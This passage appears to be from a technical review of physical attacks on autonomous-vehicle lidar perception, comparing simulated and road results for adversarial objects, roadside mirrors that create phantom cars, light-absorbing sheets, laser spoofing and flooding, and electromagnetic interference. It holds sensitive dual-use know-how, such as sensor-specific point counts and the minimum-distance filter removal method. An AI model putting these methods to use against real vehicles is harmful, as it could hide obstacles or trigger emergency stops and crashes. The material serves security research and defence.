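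Outdoors, the object stood next to a bicycle 6.7 m from the lidar. The success rate stayed above 85% at distances of 6.3 m to 7.3 m with the angle unchanged, and above 80% for rotations of up to 6° at about the original distance. In software, the attack tolerated shifts of a metre either way and rotations of up to 10°. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers the one-metre outdoor range in a tenth of a second, which is how long most automotive lidars take to complete one scan. If the effect fades quickly outside this range, the detector would have many other scans in which to find the bicycle.

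The researchers say that changing the angle weakens the attack more than changing the distance because it alters the object's point cloud more. This fits the sampling explanation, but the outdoor test had no flowerpot or box for comparison, so it can't distinguish a loss of the shape's adversarial effect from a change in how easily the detectors recognize a bicycle from that side.

### Scan sampling, optics and other causes

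Scan sampling is the only cause with fairly direct evidence. In SVL, rebuilding the shapes recovered 38 of the 54 percentage points lost against PointPillars at 15 m, and 22 of the 42 lost against PointRCNN. The simulator, car and virtual lidar stayed the same, so the difference must come from the objects. Size is an unlikely explanation, because the rebuilt versions of the five shapes in the moving tests covered about two thirds less area from behind than the originals. The remaining losses could come from SVL's car models, differences between its scan pattern and KITTI's, or sampling errors that flat surfaces don't prevent.

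The evidence on missing optics is only indirect, because neither of the two results here measures how much a real sensor would weaken a finely tuned shape. In software tests, MSF-ADV's altered cones still fooled both detectors 76% of the time when no corner had moved more than half a centimetre along any axis. That is a quarter of the scatter in Rife and Li's wall readings, so a real lidar would probably lose much of the pattern. In AE-Morpher, smoothing the simulated scans cut the share of rebuilt shapes that fooled PointPillars from 84% to 22.5%. But that filter was designed to break the attack, and a wide beam would blur the surface much less.

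The printed cubes kept their effect on a real sensor, as one would expect of large, coarse shapes. But this is weak evidence that optics don't matter, because neither test had a matching simulation of the printed cube along the car's actual path.

The remaining gaps have too many possible causes to separate. AE-Morpher lost between 4 and 29 percentage points from SVL to the road, depending on which simulated approach and road test are compared. The lidar, car, mounting position, surroundings and detection software all changed at once. The drone attack's drop from 93% to 88.5% combines changes in sensor, location and mix of distances. MSF-ADV's cones have no gap to measure, because the full-sized cone exists only in software and the full-sized print was a cube.

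Physical adversarial objects can make a detector fail on real scans, and in several tests a plain object didn't have the same effect. The table gives the share of frames or trials in which each attack worked, unless otherwise noted.

| Attack and object | Lidar and detector | Recording | Control | Software or simulator | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv, printed cube | HDL-64E, Apollo 2.0 | Apparently one pass per object; 36 frames, 18 for the control | Plain box missed in 6 of 18 frames | 91–96% at the placements used in the search | 36 of 36 |
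| MSF-ADV, printed 75 cm cube | HDL-64E, Apollo 2.5 | Drives in front and to the left; 108 frames, 99 for the control | Plain cube missed in 15 of 99 frames | 91–100%, for other objects | 107 of 108 |
| MSF-ADV, miniature cone | VLP-16 and camera, Apollo 5.5 | 20 positions | Plain printed cone missed at 1 of 20 | 100%, full-sized cone | 18 of 20 |
| AE-Morpher, object on roof | RS-LiDAR-16, PointPillars | Apparently one approach from 12 m; no frame count | Plain cardboard: car always found | 85–100%, approaches from 10 and 15 m | 71.4% |
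| AE-Morpher, object on boot | RS-LiDAR-16, PointPillars | Apparently one approach, 12 m to 3 m; no frame count | No separate result | 85–100%, approaches from 10 and 15 m | 80.8% |
| Drones, Zhu and colleagues | Ouster OS1-64, PIXOR | Six or seven approaches, inferred from speed; 801 frames | Car found without drones | 93% | 88.5% |
| LiDAttack, 20 cm object indoors | Livox Mid-40, three detectors | Probably about 20 trials per rate | Flowerpot and box: 0–15% | 75–94% with 40 added points | 75–90% |
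| LiDAttack, 20 cm object outdoors | Livox Mid-40 | Several distances and angles; no frame count | None | 75–94% with 40 added points | Over 85% from 6.3 m to 7.3 m |
| Cardboard or ball, Zhang and colleagues | VLP-32C, PIXOR | 30 frames per case, all successful attacks | None | 86–89% of cars missed | No attack rate; defence restored 80–93% |

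## Mirrors and materials that return little light

Adversarial shapes mislead the detector, whereas mirrors and materials that return almost no light corrupt the lidar measurement itself. CARLA's lidar ignores materials, so it reproduces neither effect. A test in unmodified CARLA would therefore not reveal that a mirror can make a car stop for a nonexistent obstacle, as has happened with a real car.

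### How a mirror moves a point

A mirror sends nearly all of a pulse off in one direction. If the pulse then hits an ordinary object, part of the light scatters back to the sensor by the same route, via the mirror. The lidar times the whole trip but has no record of the bend:

measured distance = sensor to mirror + mirror to object

It places the point at that distance along the direction in which it fired.

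Suppose a mirror stands 6 m straight ahead of a lidar, turned 45° so that it deflects a pulse 90° to the left, onto a parked car 4 m from the mirror. The light travels 20 m out and back and arrives after about 67 nanoseconds. The lidar therefore records a point 10 m straight ahead, 4 m behind the mirror. If a real wall stands 9 m ahead, the lidar records no point on it, because the mirror diverts the pulse. Neighbouring pulses behave the same way, and together their points form a phantom, a left-right reversed copy of the car, where a person looking into the mirror would see it.

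A plain ray caster stops at the mirror and reports a point at 6 m. It correctly omits the wall, but it shows a flat board where the real lidar shows a car 4 m farther away.

Geometry doesn't determine how bright the points are. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to filter out the phantom points that mirrors create, measured brightness in road recordings. The mirror boards themselves returned some points, which were 4 to 13 times as bright as their surroundings. The phantoms were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as other surfaces at the same range. The light that produces a phantom reflects off the mirror twice, but a mirror that reflects 90% of light would still leave 81% after both reflections, so most of the dimness probably comes from the reflected object.

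### The 2025 mirror study

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to hide a real object and to create false ones. In the removal tests, they put a mirror between a stationary Ouster lidar and a traffic cone 4 m away. The cone's points disappeared at all four mirror tilts, in both ten-second runs at each tilt. The mirror reflected the pulses onto the road surface, and Autoware's occupancy grid, its map of free and blocked ground, showed a clear road where the cone stood. An opaque board would also have hidden the cone, but the lidar would have detected the board.

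For the injection tests, the team drove a car past a roadside mirror at 8 km/h, using three mirror areas and three tilts. According to Bouferroum's team, which shares several members with Yahia's, the mirror reflected the approaching car, so the car's lidar detected a phantom of the car itself. Phantoms appeared in every configuration, and larger mirrors produced denser ones. CenterPoint, the detector in the car's Autoware software, labelled the phantom "unknown" with the smallest mirror. It reported a car at 65% confidence with the middle mirror and at 74% with the largest.

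The researchers then let Autoware drive with the largest mirror in place, and the car came to a full stop at each of the three mirror tilts. At one tilt the phantom appeared only a few metres away and the car braked hard, while at another it appeared before the car had begun its turn. The study doesn't give the number of runs, so these stops don't establish a success rate. All of them happened in dry weather at low speed.

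Bouferroum and colleagues later ran detectors on nine recordings of the attack. Of the 216 scans that contained a phantom, CenterPoint labelled it a car in only 13 and PointPillars in 4. But Autoware also stops for obstacles it can't classify, and with the largest mirror, a tracked phantom overlapped the car's path in 41 of 85 scans. Counting only "car" labels would put the attack's success rate at about 6% with CenterPoint and miss most of the danger.

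### What the study simulated

The 2025 study's version of CARLA generates phantom objects from formulas instead of simulating reflected rays. Yahia's team fitted these formulas to the outdoor recordings. They predict, from the mirror's distance, tilt and area, how likely a phantom is to appear, how many points it has and where its centre lies. The software then scatters that many points at random around the predicted centre and adds them to CARLA's scan, so the false points don't follow the sensor's scan lines. It doesn't simulate hidden objects because it removes no points from the scan, so a real wall behind the mirror would stay visible.

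In all three simulated configurations that the study lists, the car made an emergency stop and the car behind ran into it. The road tests also showed that a phantom can stop a car, but the simulated phantom came from the road recordings, which weakens this result as evidence for the simulation. The simulated car also ran one of CARLA's standard driving agents, with no named lidar detector, so its emergency stop for a phantom of 25 points is little evidence of what Autoware would do. The road tests had no following car, so the collisions occurred only in simulation, where the car was travelling at about 25 km/h.

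The number of points is easier to compare, because Bouferroum's team labelled the phantom points in the road recordings by hand:

| Mirror tilt and area | Points in the simulated phantom | Average per scan on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 30°, smallest | about 200 | 105 |
| 45°, middle | about 55 | 77 |
| 60°, largest | about 25 | 37 |

*The simulated counts are for one distance each. The road averages cover all labelled scans of the approach.*

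By this measure, the simulated counts are accurate to within a factor of two. But the appendix of the 2025 study gives a maximum of 25 points on the road for the smallest mirror at 30°, an eighth of the simulated figure. The two road counts apparently come from the same recordings, so they can't both be complete. The hand labels seem more trustworthy, since the earlier count came from subtracting a scan without the mirror and grouping the remaining points.

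The phantom's position is harder to check because the published formulas seem to contain mistakes. The formula for sideways position includes the tangent of twice the tilt, which is undefined at 45°, one of the three tilts tested. For a mirror 4 m away and tilted by 30°, the distance formula with the published coefficients gives a phantom 3.8 m from the lidar, but a reflected path can't be shorter than the distance to the mirror.

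### Tracing the reflection

Bouferroum's team replaced the random cluster with points calculated from the mirror's geometry. They placed a second virtual lidar at the mirror image of the first and kept only the points it would detect through the mirror's outline. Their software then moved these points onto the first lidar's beams, at a distance equal to the length of the reflected path, and deleted any points the mirror would block. In an indoor test with a real mirror, the measured points around the phantom were a median of 6 cm from the nearest predicted point.

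Autoware then drove through the CARLA scene. It stopped in all 20 runs with the mirror and in none of the 20 runs with the same board but the reflection switched off. The second condition is practically what plain CARLA computes for a mirror, so a standard simulator would miss the entire attack here. The stops were short, with a median of 0.88 seconds at one tilt and none as long as 2 seconds. Even so, in all five runs with a following car, that car hit the stopped one.

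In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found much the same for localization, where software estimates a vehicle's position by matching each scan to earlier ones. They simulated a moving mirror by reflecting recorded lidar points across its plane. To check the method, they compared a simulated scan with a scan of a real mirror and reported a mismatch of 0.028 m. However, their formula adds squared distances in both directions, so the typical error may be closer to 0.12 m.

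The team then separated the mirror's two effects in simulation, using three localization programs:

| Simulated effect | Average position error |
|---|---|
| No mirror | 0.06–0.21 m |
| Blocked points only | 0.13–0.24 m |
| Reflected points only | 2.2–3.3 m |
| Both | 2.3–3.3 m |

A simulator that treats the mirror as an opaque board models only the blocked points, and would have found the mirror nearly harmless.

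In the physical test the error was 3.5 to 6.0 m, so even the simulation with reflections understated the attack. Nagata's team attributes the larger error mainly to the change of lidar, from a VLP-32C in simulation to an AT128 on the road. The AT128's finer scan puts more beams on a distant mirror, and its narrower view makes the false points a larger share of the total. The mirror's size and movement also differed, so the gap has no single explanation. The AT128 uses pulse fingerprinting to defend against laser spoofing, but this doesn't protect against mirrors because the reflected light is the sensor's own.

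The simulated scans had correct geometry but differed from real scans in other ways. Bouferroum's team had to take the phantom's brightness from the road recordings. They also trained five published models on simulated scans alone to detect phantom points. The models found at least 96.6% of the phantom points in new simulated drives but only 0.1% to 56% in the road recordings, where at most 3% of the points they removed belonged to a phantom. They had presumably learned regularities of CARLA's scans that real scans lack. The team's own filter, which applies fixed rules about geometry, brightness and persistence, removed 99% of the phantom points in simulation and 96% on the road.

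### Gaps that look like cars

A material that returns no light leaves a hole in the point cloud. Real cars also leave holes, because they block the view of the road behind them, and some detectors have learned to treat such a hole as evidence of a car. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes Shadow Hack, an attack that exploits this association. The attacker lays a flat sheet on the road, and the detector reports a car on top of it.

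The weakness comes from the training data. In KITTI, annotators drew boxes around cars they could see in the camera image even when the lidar had not hit them. Of the 28,242 car boxes, 332 contain no lidar points, and about a tenth contain ten or fewer.

Kobayashi's team simulated the attack in AWSIM, which has no such material by default. They represented the sheet as an ideal surface that never appears in the point cloud, and searched for the gap shape that produced false cars over the widest range of distances. PointPillars then reported a car in 100% of frames at 11 to 21 m, and SECOND-IoU, a version of SECOND, did so in about 100% at 8 to 23 m. PointRCNN did not report one at any distance, so the attack worked on two of the three detectors. All three used a confidence threshold of only 0.1, which favours the attack.

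For the physical test, the team laid a mirrored sheet on a road and recorded 50 scans at each of five distances with a stationary 64-line Ouster lidar:

| Distance | PointPillars, simulated | PointPillars, physical | SECOND-IoU, simulated | SECOND-IoU, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% | Outside effective range | 0% |
| 10 m | Edge of effective range | 100% | About 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 100% | 98% | About 100% | 0% |
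| 20 m | 100% | 0% | About 100% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% | Outside effective range | 0% |

The PointPillars results could mean that the real attack was weaker, but they would also fit an effective range of 10 to 19 m, a metre or two closer than in simulation. Small differences in geometry can cause such a shift. In AWSIM, raising the lidar by 30 cm moved the start of the fully effective range from 11 to 15 m. At 20 m, this sensor's scan lines meet the road almost 3 m apart and only one or two of them cross the sheet, so the "shadow" is only one or two missing stretches of line.

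A shift does not explain the result for SECOND-IoU, which failed at 15 m, in the middle of its simulated range. Kobayashi's team attributes this failure to noise in the real scans, but the sheet itself may also be a cause. In a separate test with this model of lidar, the sheet removed about 98% of the points on average but only 84% at 13 m, probably because its surface was uneven. The team did not measure removal beyond 14 m, and AWSIM simulates an ideal surface without bumps.

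In the same test, an infrared-absorbing cloth removed 99.5% of the points on a VLP-16, but less than 10% at most distances on two Ouster sensors and a Hesai one. An infrared-blocking film worked well on several sensors but often removed less than half the points on the Hesai. Water droplets on the mirrored sheet brought back enough points to spoil the gap. AWSIM would have predicted the same success in all these cases because it models only a single, ideal material.

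The detector's training labels limit these results more than optics does. In simulation, the attack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, two driving datasets that label only objects with at least one lidar point. It also became much less effective when the team relabelled KITTI by a similar rule. The physical results therefore apply to detectors trained on KITTI's original labels, and a car whose developers used other data may not have the weakness.

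### Attacks that a simulator cannot show

Yahia's and Kobayashi's teams each knew the effect before simulating it. Yahia's team measured phantoms outdoors and then wrote software to draw them in CARLA. Kobayashi's team knew that certain materials leave gaps and configured AWSIM to produce one. Neither simulator would have revealed the attack without these changes.

Once researchers have added the effect to a simulator, they can learn more about it by simulation. Kobayashi's simulations of two more lidars showed that the effective distance depends on the spacing of the scan lines where they meet the road. How widely such results apply depends on how researchers modeled the effect. A formula fitted to recordings of one car and one set of mirrors can only reproduce what is in those recordings. The law of reflection also applies to other objects and positions, and Bouferroum's team used it to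 simulate phantoms of a parked car and approaches at up to 35 km/h. But their extension covers only a single reflection in a flat, stationary mirror, so it would not show the effect of a curved mirror or of two reflective surfaces facing each other.

Ignoring how materials reflect light matters most when a simulated search finds nothing. Suppose researchers place thousands of objects beside a road in CARLA and find none that make the car brake without cause. A mirror would get the same result as a wooden board of the same size, however many runs they made. The search could therefore support a claim about shapes, but not about roadside objects in general.

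A simulator that traces reflected rays, such as AGX Dynamics, could produce a mirror phantom that nobody had planned, as long as the scene contained a mirror with the right properties. Materials that return little light are harder to simulate because the outcome also depends on the receiver. To predict that the same cloth disappears on a VLP-16 but stays visible on an Ouster, a simulator would need the cloth's infrared reflectivity at shallow angles, each sensor's pulse strength and the weakest return each sensor accepts.

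## Laboratory measurements of spoofing on real lidar sensors

A mirror can only give a lidar a misplaced copy of something already in the scene, but a laser aimed at the receiver can in principle create points where there is no object. Software studies of fake objects relied on this. They assumed that the attacker could inject points in a chosen pattern, usually about 200 per scan. The figure of 200 came from experiments on one sensor, the VLP-16, in which the number of false points rose from about 10 in 2017 to 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. According to Sato and colleagues, none of those experiments demonstrated or measured control over where the points appeared.

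Early spoofers could inject at most 200 points and cover less than 8° of the lidar's view, while a car just ahead returns about 2,000 points and takes up 15°. Since the spoofers couldn't reproduce a whole car, researchers searched for sparse patterns that a detector would mistake for one, as in the 2019 attack on Apollo.

### Control over a VLP-16

With better equipment than earlier teams had, Sato's team injected 6,523 false points into a sector of about 83° in an indoor VLP-16 scan. With 16 channels and steps of 0.2°, the sensor takes roughly 6,600 measurements there, so the attack replaced 98.5% of them. The team recognized false points by their intensity, because a laser shining directly into the receiver is much stronger than a reflection from the laboratory wall, and estimates that this method identifies 96% of the injected points.

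The count hardly fell with distance. At 10 m it was 6,131 indoors and 6,514 outdoors in daylight. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) had reported fewer than 1,000 affected points outdoors at that distance. Cao's team thought that infrared light from the sun might be interfering with the sensor, but Sato's team suspects that the earlier laser beam spread too much before reaching it. If so, the lower figures reflected the limits of the attackers' equipment rather than those of the VLP-16, and a software study that adopted them as a limit would have been out of date within a year.

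Sato's team also drew recognizable text, a car and a person in the point cloud, and measured how far the points were from their intended positions. Within one scan, the error along the beam was about 10 cm, which corresponds to a timing error of two thirds of a nanosecond. The whole pattern also moved about 35 cm nearer or farther from scan to scan. Both errors come from the timing of the attacker's equipment, so they could shrink as the equipment improves.

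The two errors would affect driving software differently. An error of 10 cm is five times the scatter that Rife and Li measured on a real wall, but a false car would keep its general shape. The shift between scans moves the whole car without changing its shape. If the shifts are independent, the car typically jumps about 50 cm (35 cm × √2) from one scan to the next, which at ten scans per second looks like a speed of 5 m/s. These jumps would not affect a detector that processes one scan at a time, but they might affect a tracker. A digital test that pastes the same points into every scan omits them.

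### Results on seven sensors

The study covered nine lidars and gives point counts for seven of them. The removal figures come from an attack that floods the receiver with pulses:

| Sensor | Features that affect spoofing | False points injected | Share of attacked sector | Real points removed by flooding | Chosen pattern possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | 98.5% | 5,358 | Yes |
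| VLP-32C (2017) | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 82.9% | 8,778 | No |
| OS1-32 (2019) | Timing randomization; fires 32 lasers at once | 28* | 43.8% | 28* | No |
| RealSense L515 (2019) | Timing randomization | 321 | 0.1% | about 206,000 | No |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | Timing randomization | 19,182 | 79.9% | about 19,200 | No |
| XT32 (2020) | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% | 113 | No |
| Helios 5515 (2021) | Timing randomization | 3,203 | 19.4% | 4,108 | No |

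*\* The test laser did not match the OS1-32's wavelength. The share column refers to injected points.*

The injection counts measure different abilities on different sensors. On the two Velodyne sensors, the team timed its pulses to the sensor's scan. On the other five, it fired without knowing when the sensor would measure and tried to produce as many false points as possible. As a result, the Horizon recorded almost three times as many false points as the VLP-16, but they were scattered at random and obscured the laboratory room in the published scan.

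The "no" entries for the newer sensors are also inferred from how those sensors work rather than from failed attempts to spoof a car-shaped pattern on each one. Sato and colleagues measured the sensors' pulses, found that their timing or form was unpredictable, and concluded that placing points in a chosen pattern was virtually impossible. This reasoning is sound for patterns that need precise positions. How much of a coarse shape an attacker could still produce depends on how unpredictable the sensor's pulses are.

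The OS1-32's count of 28 points, less than 1/200 of the VLP-16's, is the easiest to misread as resistance to spoofing, because the team could not obtain a sufficiently strong laser at Ouster's unusual wavelength. The 28 points got through despite the mismatch, apparently in two neighbouring columns of 32 points each. This result is almost no help in judging how well the OS1-32's timing randomization would work against a matching laser.

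An uncommon wavelength may still protect a sensor in practice, as long as matching lasers are hard to get, but it is not enough on its own. The standard test laser affected the L515, which also uses an uncommon wavelength but lacks a filter to block light at other wavelengths.

### Lasers that fire together

The VLP-16 fires one laser at a time, so each false pulse changes one point. The VLP-32C fires two at once, the 128-channel VLS-128 fires eight, and the OS1-32 fires a whole column of 32. The attacker's beam is too wide to hit just one receiver, so all of them register the same delay. On the VLP-32C, false points always came in pairs at equal distances. On the VLS-128, the team could move points only in groups of eight.

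Simultaneous firing therefore lets an attacker create more points with each pulse but gives them less control over those points. It ruins an optimized pattern in which neighbouring points need different distances. It should interfere much less with faking the back of a van, because the points in one column of an upright surface are at nearly the same distance. Sato's team also doubts that simultaneous firing alone would prevent fake objects.

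Ray casters leave out the firing order, which only becomes important when something other than the sensor's own light arrives.

### Random timing

To place a false point, an attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire, because the sensor measures the delay from that moment. Suppose the attacker wants a point 20 m away, and the sensor fires 10 nanoseconds later than predicted. The false pulse then arrives 10 nanoseconds too soon after firing:

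position error = 300,000,000 m/s × 0.00000001 s / 2 = 1.5 m

The point appears at 18.5 m. With random firing times, each false point gets a different error. The real points stay where they are because the sensor measures each return from the actual firing time.

Sato's team measured the intervals between pulses on five sensors with this feature. The published table converts the variation into metres, but its values are about twice what the formula gives, so the conversion seems to have left out the division by two:

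| Sensor | Variation in firing interval | Position error from the formula | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios 5515 | Standard deviation 5 ns | Standard deviation 0.75 m | 1.5 m |
| RealSense L515 | Standard deviation 25 ns | Standard deviation 3.75 m | 7.5 m |
| Livox Horizon | Up to 150 ns either way | Up to 22.5 m | 45.0 m |
| OS1-32 | Up to 200 ns either way | Up to 30 m | 57.7 m |
| Leddar Pixell | Up to 650 ns either way | Up to 97.5 m | 191.3 m |

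The study recommends a standard deviation of at least 0.75 m, which matches the halved figure for the Helios. The team measured the point counts directly, so the mistake doesn't affect them. But the team's digital tests of detectors used the larger values, which made the attacker's task harder than the measured intervals imply.

On the Horizon, a false car would be spread over tens of metres and have no recognizable shape. On the Helios, its flat rear would become a cloud a metre or two deep. This would destroy a pattern that needs precise positions but leave a car-sized cluster of points. These figures also assume that the attacker predicts only one pulse ahead. If every interval varies independently, the errors add up, and after 100 pulses the standard deviation on the Helios would be 7.5 m.

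Specifying only that a sensor has timing randomization is therefore too coarse for a software test. The test would need errors of under a metre to model the Helios and up to a hundred metres to model the Pixell.

### Pulses with a fingerprint

Hesai's XT32 has a different defense. It sends two pulses in quick succession for each measurement and apparently accepts a return only if the gap between the pulses is right. Sato's team inferred this from the recorded signal, since Hesai does not document it. Random false pulses sometimes had the right gap, which produced the 113 false points, about 2% of the points in the attacked sector.

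Yoshida and colleagues note that lidar makers introduced random timing and fingerprints to stop neighbouring lidars from disturbing each other. A simple fingerprint is enough for that purpose, because another car's lidar won't imitate it. An attacker might try to imitate it, and Sato's team thinks the XT32's fingerprint has too little randomness to stop every false point.

A more complex fingerprint shortens the lidar's range. Eye-safety rules limit the total power, so if a sensor splits each measurement into four pulses, each pulse gets a quarter of the power and is detectable only half as far away. In general, N pulses reduce the range by a factor of √N. Random timing does not reduce the range, which is one reason Sato's team recommends it for future lidars.

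More recent work has not settled how much protection fingerprints give. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a lidar chip designed to resist spoofing, notes that adaptive versions of the flooding attack still work on lidars with timing fingerprints. The chip is meant to withstand an attacker who may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random values chosen for each shot. Withstanding such an attacker is a much stricter requirement than telling two ordinary lidars apart.

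### Removal without prediction

An attacker who only wants to hide an object doesn't need to send a specific pattern of pulses. Sato's team flooded the receiver with pulses so that a false pulse arrived during nearly every measurement. The real points then jumped to random distances or disappeared. Randomizing the sensor's timing doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the sensor fires.

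The flood removed 78% of the points in the attacked sector on the VLP-16 and 25% on the Helios. The Helios figure is lower because that sensor has an unusually tall field of view, 70°, and the attacker's beam covered only the middle of it. In that middle part, which contains the cars and pedestrians, the share removed was similar to that on other sensors. The real attack could therefore erase a car in front of the Helios, whereas a software test that removed a random quarter of all the sensor's points would leave the car largely intact.

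In the injection test, the L515 lost about 206,000 real points but recorded only 321 false ones. Its maximum range is 9 m, so most of the randomly timed pulses probably fell outside it and produced no point. The XT32 was the only sensor whose defence clearly stopped the attack, again with 113 points affected.

In a demonstration with real cars, the flood made five vehicles in front of a lidar disappear from Apollo's detections for 100 scans in a row, or just over ten seconds. The scans all show the same scene, so this is closer to one successful trial than to 100. But the detector received the sensor's points unedited, including any noise the attack left behind.

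Two of the nine sensors have no point counts. One of them, the Leddar Pixell, was vulnerable in a way that the others were not. It is a flash lidar, which lights a wide area at once instead of scanning it with a narrow beam. When the team sent the sensor's own light back to it with a delay, an entire row of readings moved far into the distance, which would hide anything in that row. On a scanning lidar, the same attack affects only a few directions and puts the false points behind the attacker's device.

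### The filter that deletes real objects

Lidars have a minimum-distance filter because reflections from the sensor's housing or the car's roof are common at close range and short delays are hard to measure accurately. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues devised the attack that turns this filter against real objects. It takes two steps, each of them harmless on its own:

1. The attacker adds a strong false return just in front of the sensor. The sensor normally keeps only the strongest return in each direction, so it discards the weaker reflection from the real object.
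2. The filter finds a point that is too close and deletes it. No point is left in that direction.

The vulnerable zone depends on the software as well as the sensor. The VLP-16 itself deletes points closer than 40 cm. Apollo's default minimum distance for this sensor was 90 cm and Autoware's was 40 cm, so the vulnerable zone extended more than twice as far in a car running Apollo. For the HDL-64E, Autoware's default was 2 m. Setting the software threshold to zero would not eliminate the zone, because the sensor's own filter would remain.

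In the laboratory, Cao's team could reliably remove every point in a sector of up to 45°, or about 3,600 points. A traffic cone 2 to 4 m away vanished. It vanished even when the lidar reported two returns per pulse, where one would expect the cone to appear as the second return. The team thinks the false signal was strong enough to be the only return the sensor captured. A simple rule that keeps the two strongest returns would have wrongly predicted that the cone stayed visible.

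Outdoors, the team placed the lidar on a stationary car while a pedestrian walked past 4 m in front of it. When the pedestrian entered the attacked sector, about 10 seconds into the recording, the pedestrian's points and Autoware's cluster for them disappeared. Both came back when the pedestrian left the sector at about 27 seconds. The attack weakened with distance and worked better at night, although Sato's later results suggest that this was partly due to the equipment.

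The study's best-known figures, a fall of 43% to 76% in detection, come from software. The researchers took 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, chosen because Apollo detected them with high confidence, and deleted the lidar points in a sector around each one. They left the camera images unchanged and ran three models that combine camera and lidar:

| Model | Pedestrians found, before | Pedestrians found, 4° removed | Vehicles found, before | Vehicles found, 15° removed |
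|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 8% |
| AVOD | 80% | 4% | 82% | 6% |
| Autoware's fusion | 63% | 4% | 44% | 1% |

*A detection counts if it meets each model's default overlap requirement.*

The falls are in percentage points, so even the smallest, Autoware's 43 percentage points for vehicles, is a nearly total failure, because the model found fewer than half the vehicles to begin with. None of the sectors covered every object completely. Removing all of an object's lidar points took a sector of 8° for pedestrians and 24° for vehicles, and the models failed at much smaller angles. They failed even with a working camera because all three need lidar points to decide where an object is. Autoware, for example, requires the object found by the lidar to overlap the one found by the camera, which is impossible without lidar points.

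Deleting points from KITTI scans is a reasonable way to simulate the attack, since the laboratory test removed all the points from whole sectors of a real sensor's scan. But KITTI's scans come from an HDL-64E, and the team attacked only a VLP-16. They expected the method to work on other spinning lidars because these have similar filters and firing sequences.

Sato's team tested that expectation, and the attack worked on the VLP-32C, removing 9,711 points. Simultaneous firing did not prevent it, because all the false points are meant to land in the same zone. The team judged the attack inapplicable to the five newer sensors in the table. The false pulse has to arrive within the first few nanoseconds after firing, since even a 1 m zone lasts less than 7 nanoseconds, and random timing leaves that to chance. On the XT32, the pulse would also need the right fingerprint.

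The XT32 can also measure down to a distance of zero, so it has no minimum-distance filter of its own for an attacker to exploit. This is probably the weaker of its two protections, because driving software can apply a minimum distance to any sensor's points and would then still delete a false point directly in front of the lidar.

The attack can be detected because a sector with no points is rare in normal scans. Cao's team wrote a check that raises an alarm at any horizontal gap wider than 1°. It correctly classified all 611 attacked and 75 normal scans from the real VLP-16. It was also right on 99.98% of about 7,480 normal KITTI scans, which is one or two false alarms in twelve minutes at ten scans per second. The flooding attack would probably escape this check, since it fills the sector with noise.

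### A second laser study and one without a laser

Another team besides Sato's also exceeded 200 points. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) describes an attack that injected up to 4,200 points in chosen shapes, and reports tests on two commercial lidars and three detectors. This independent result makes it unlikely that the higher counts on older sensors depend on one laboratory's equipment.

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of light to inject more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16 scan, forming a wall around the sensor. They call this five times the previous record, but it is about two and a half times the count from Sato's team. Sato's laser replaced nearly every point in less than a quarter of the circle around the sensor, while the interference replaced somewhat more than half of the points around the full circle.

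Jin's team used interference to make points disappear on all five lidars they tested, the VLP-16 and four RoboSense models. They could erase the whole scan on the VLP-16 and the RS-16, but only part of it on the other three. Three of the five lidars use coded pulses and four use random timing, but these defences check the incoming light, and the interference acts on the electronics behind the receiver. The interference could hide a car from at most 5.5 m away, compared with over 30 m for laser attacks.

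The sensor's own safety checks caused some of the missing points. Under interference, the VLP-16's temperature readings swung between −200 °C and 150 °C, and the sensor apparently treated its measurements as invalid. The researchers tested this by slowly weakening the interference. In some cases the points came back gradually, which is consistent with the interference having drowned out the reflections. In others they came back all at once, which fits a fault check switching off. Two older models, the VLP-16 and the RS-M1, shut down at close range and stayed off until someone restarted them.

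Jin's team also injected the shape of a pedestrian into the RS-16, which they list as having random timing. This partly conflicts with the finding that only the VLP-16 accepts a chosen pattern. Random timing moves false points only along the beam, so a figure can look right from the sensor's position and still be badly smeared in depth. The study shows the pattern but gives no position errors, so its precision is unclear. The VLP-16 finding applies to the seven sensors in Sato's table, not to all lidars.

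### The 200-point attacker in hindsight

The assumed number of spoofed points was too low for the VLP-16. An attacker with 6,500 points has over 30 times that number and three times what a nearby car returns. That is enough to draw the whole car without having to find a weakness in the detector. This also undermines defences built on the same assumption, such as CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, two programs that look for fake objects in a point cloud. Both rely on a spoofed car being too sparse or imprecise to pass for a real one.

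The 200-point assumption gave the attacker too much control over fake objects on the newer sensors. An attacker can hide real objects by flooding the sensor without having to produce a pattern, and flooding affected thousands of points on several of these sensors. A software study that used the 200-point limit for both attacks would overstate the danger of fake cars on a Horizon and understate the danger of hidden real cars.

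New attacks that need control over where spoofed points appear are still being published. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) misleads a vehicle about its own location and assumes that the attacker knows the sensor's scan pattern. The paper acknowledges that random timing or pulse signatures may limit the attack. There are no public spoofing measurements for the lidars on many robotaxis. Waymo's lidars are not for sale, and Sato's team could not test them.

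## Digital tests of injected and removed points

Most of the laboratory measurements cover only the point cloud. To find out how a detector reacts to an altered scan, researchers usually edit recordings in software, which lets them try thousands of attacks on any detector. The results depend on how the software represents a false point. The earliest studies allowed false points almost anywhere. Later studies restricted them to the sensor's beams, and the most detailed model also adds errors measured on a real lidar.

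### Early attacks with 60 to 200 points

In the 2019 attack on Apollo, Cao and colleagues spoofed a real VLP-16 lidar indoors, kept the 60 points that appeared reliably, and pasted them into 300 scans that Baidu's team had recorded on roads in California. They then used a search to rotate the group of points around the sensor, move it nearer or farther, and stretch its height until Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead.

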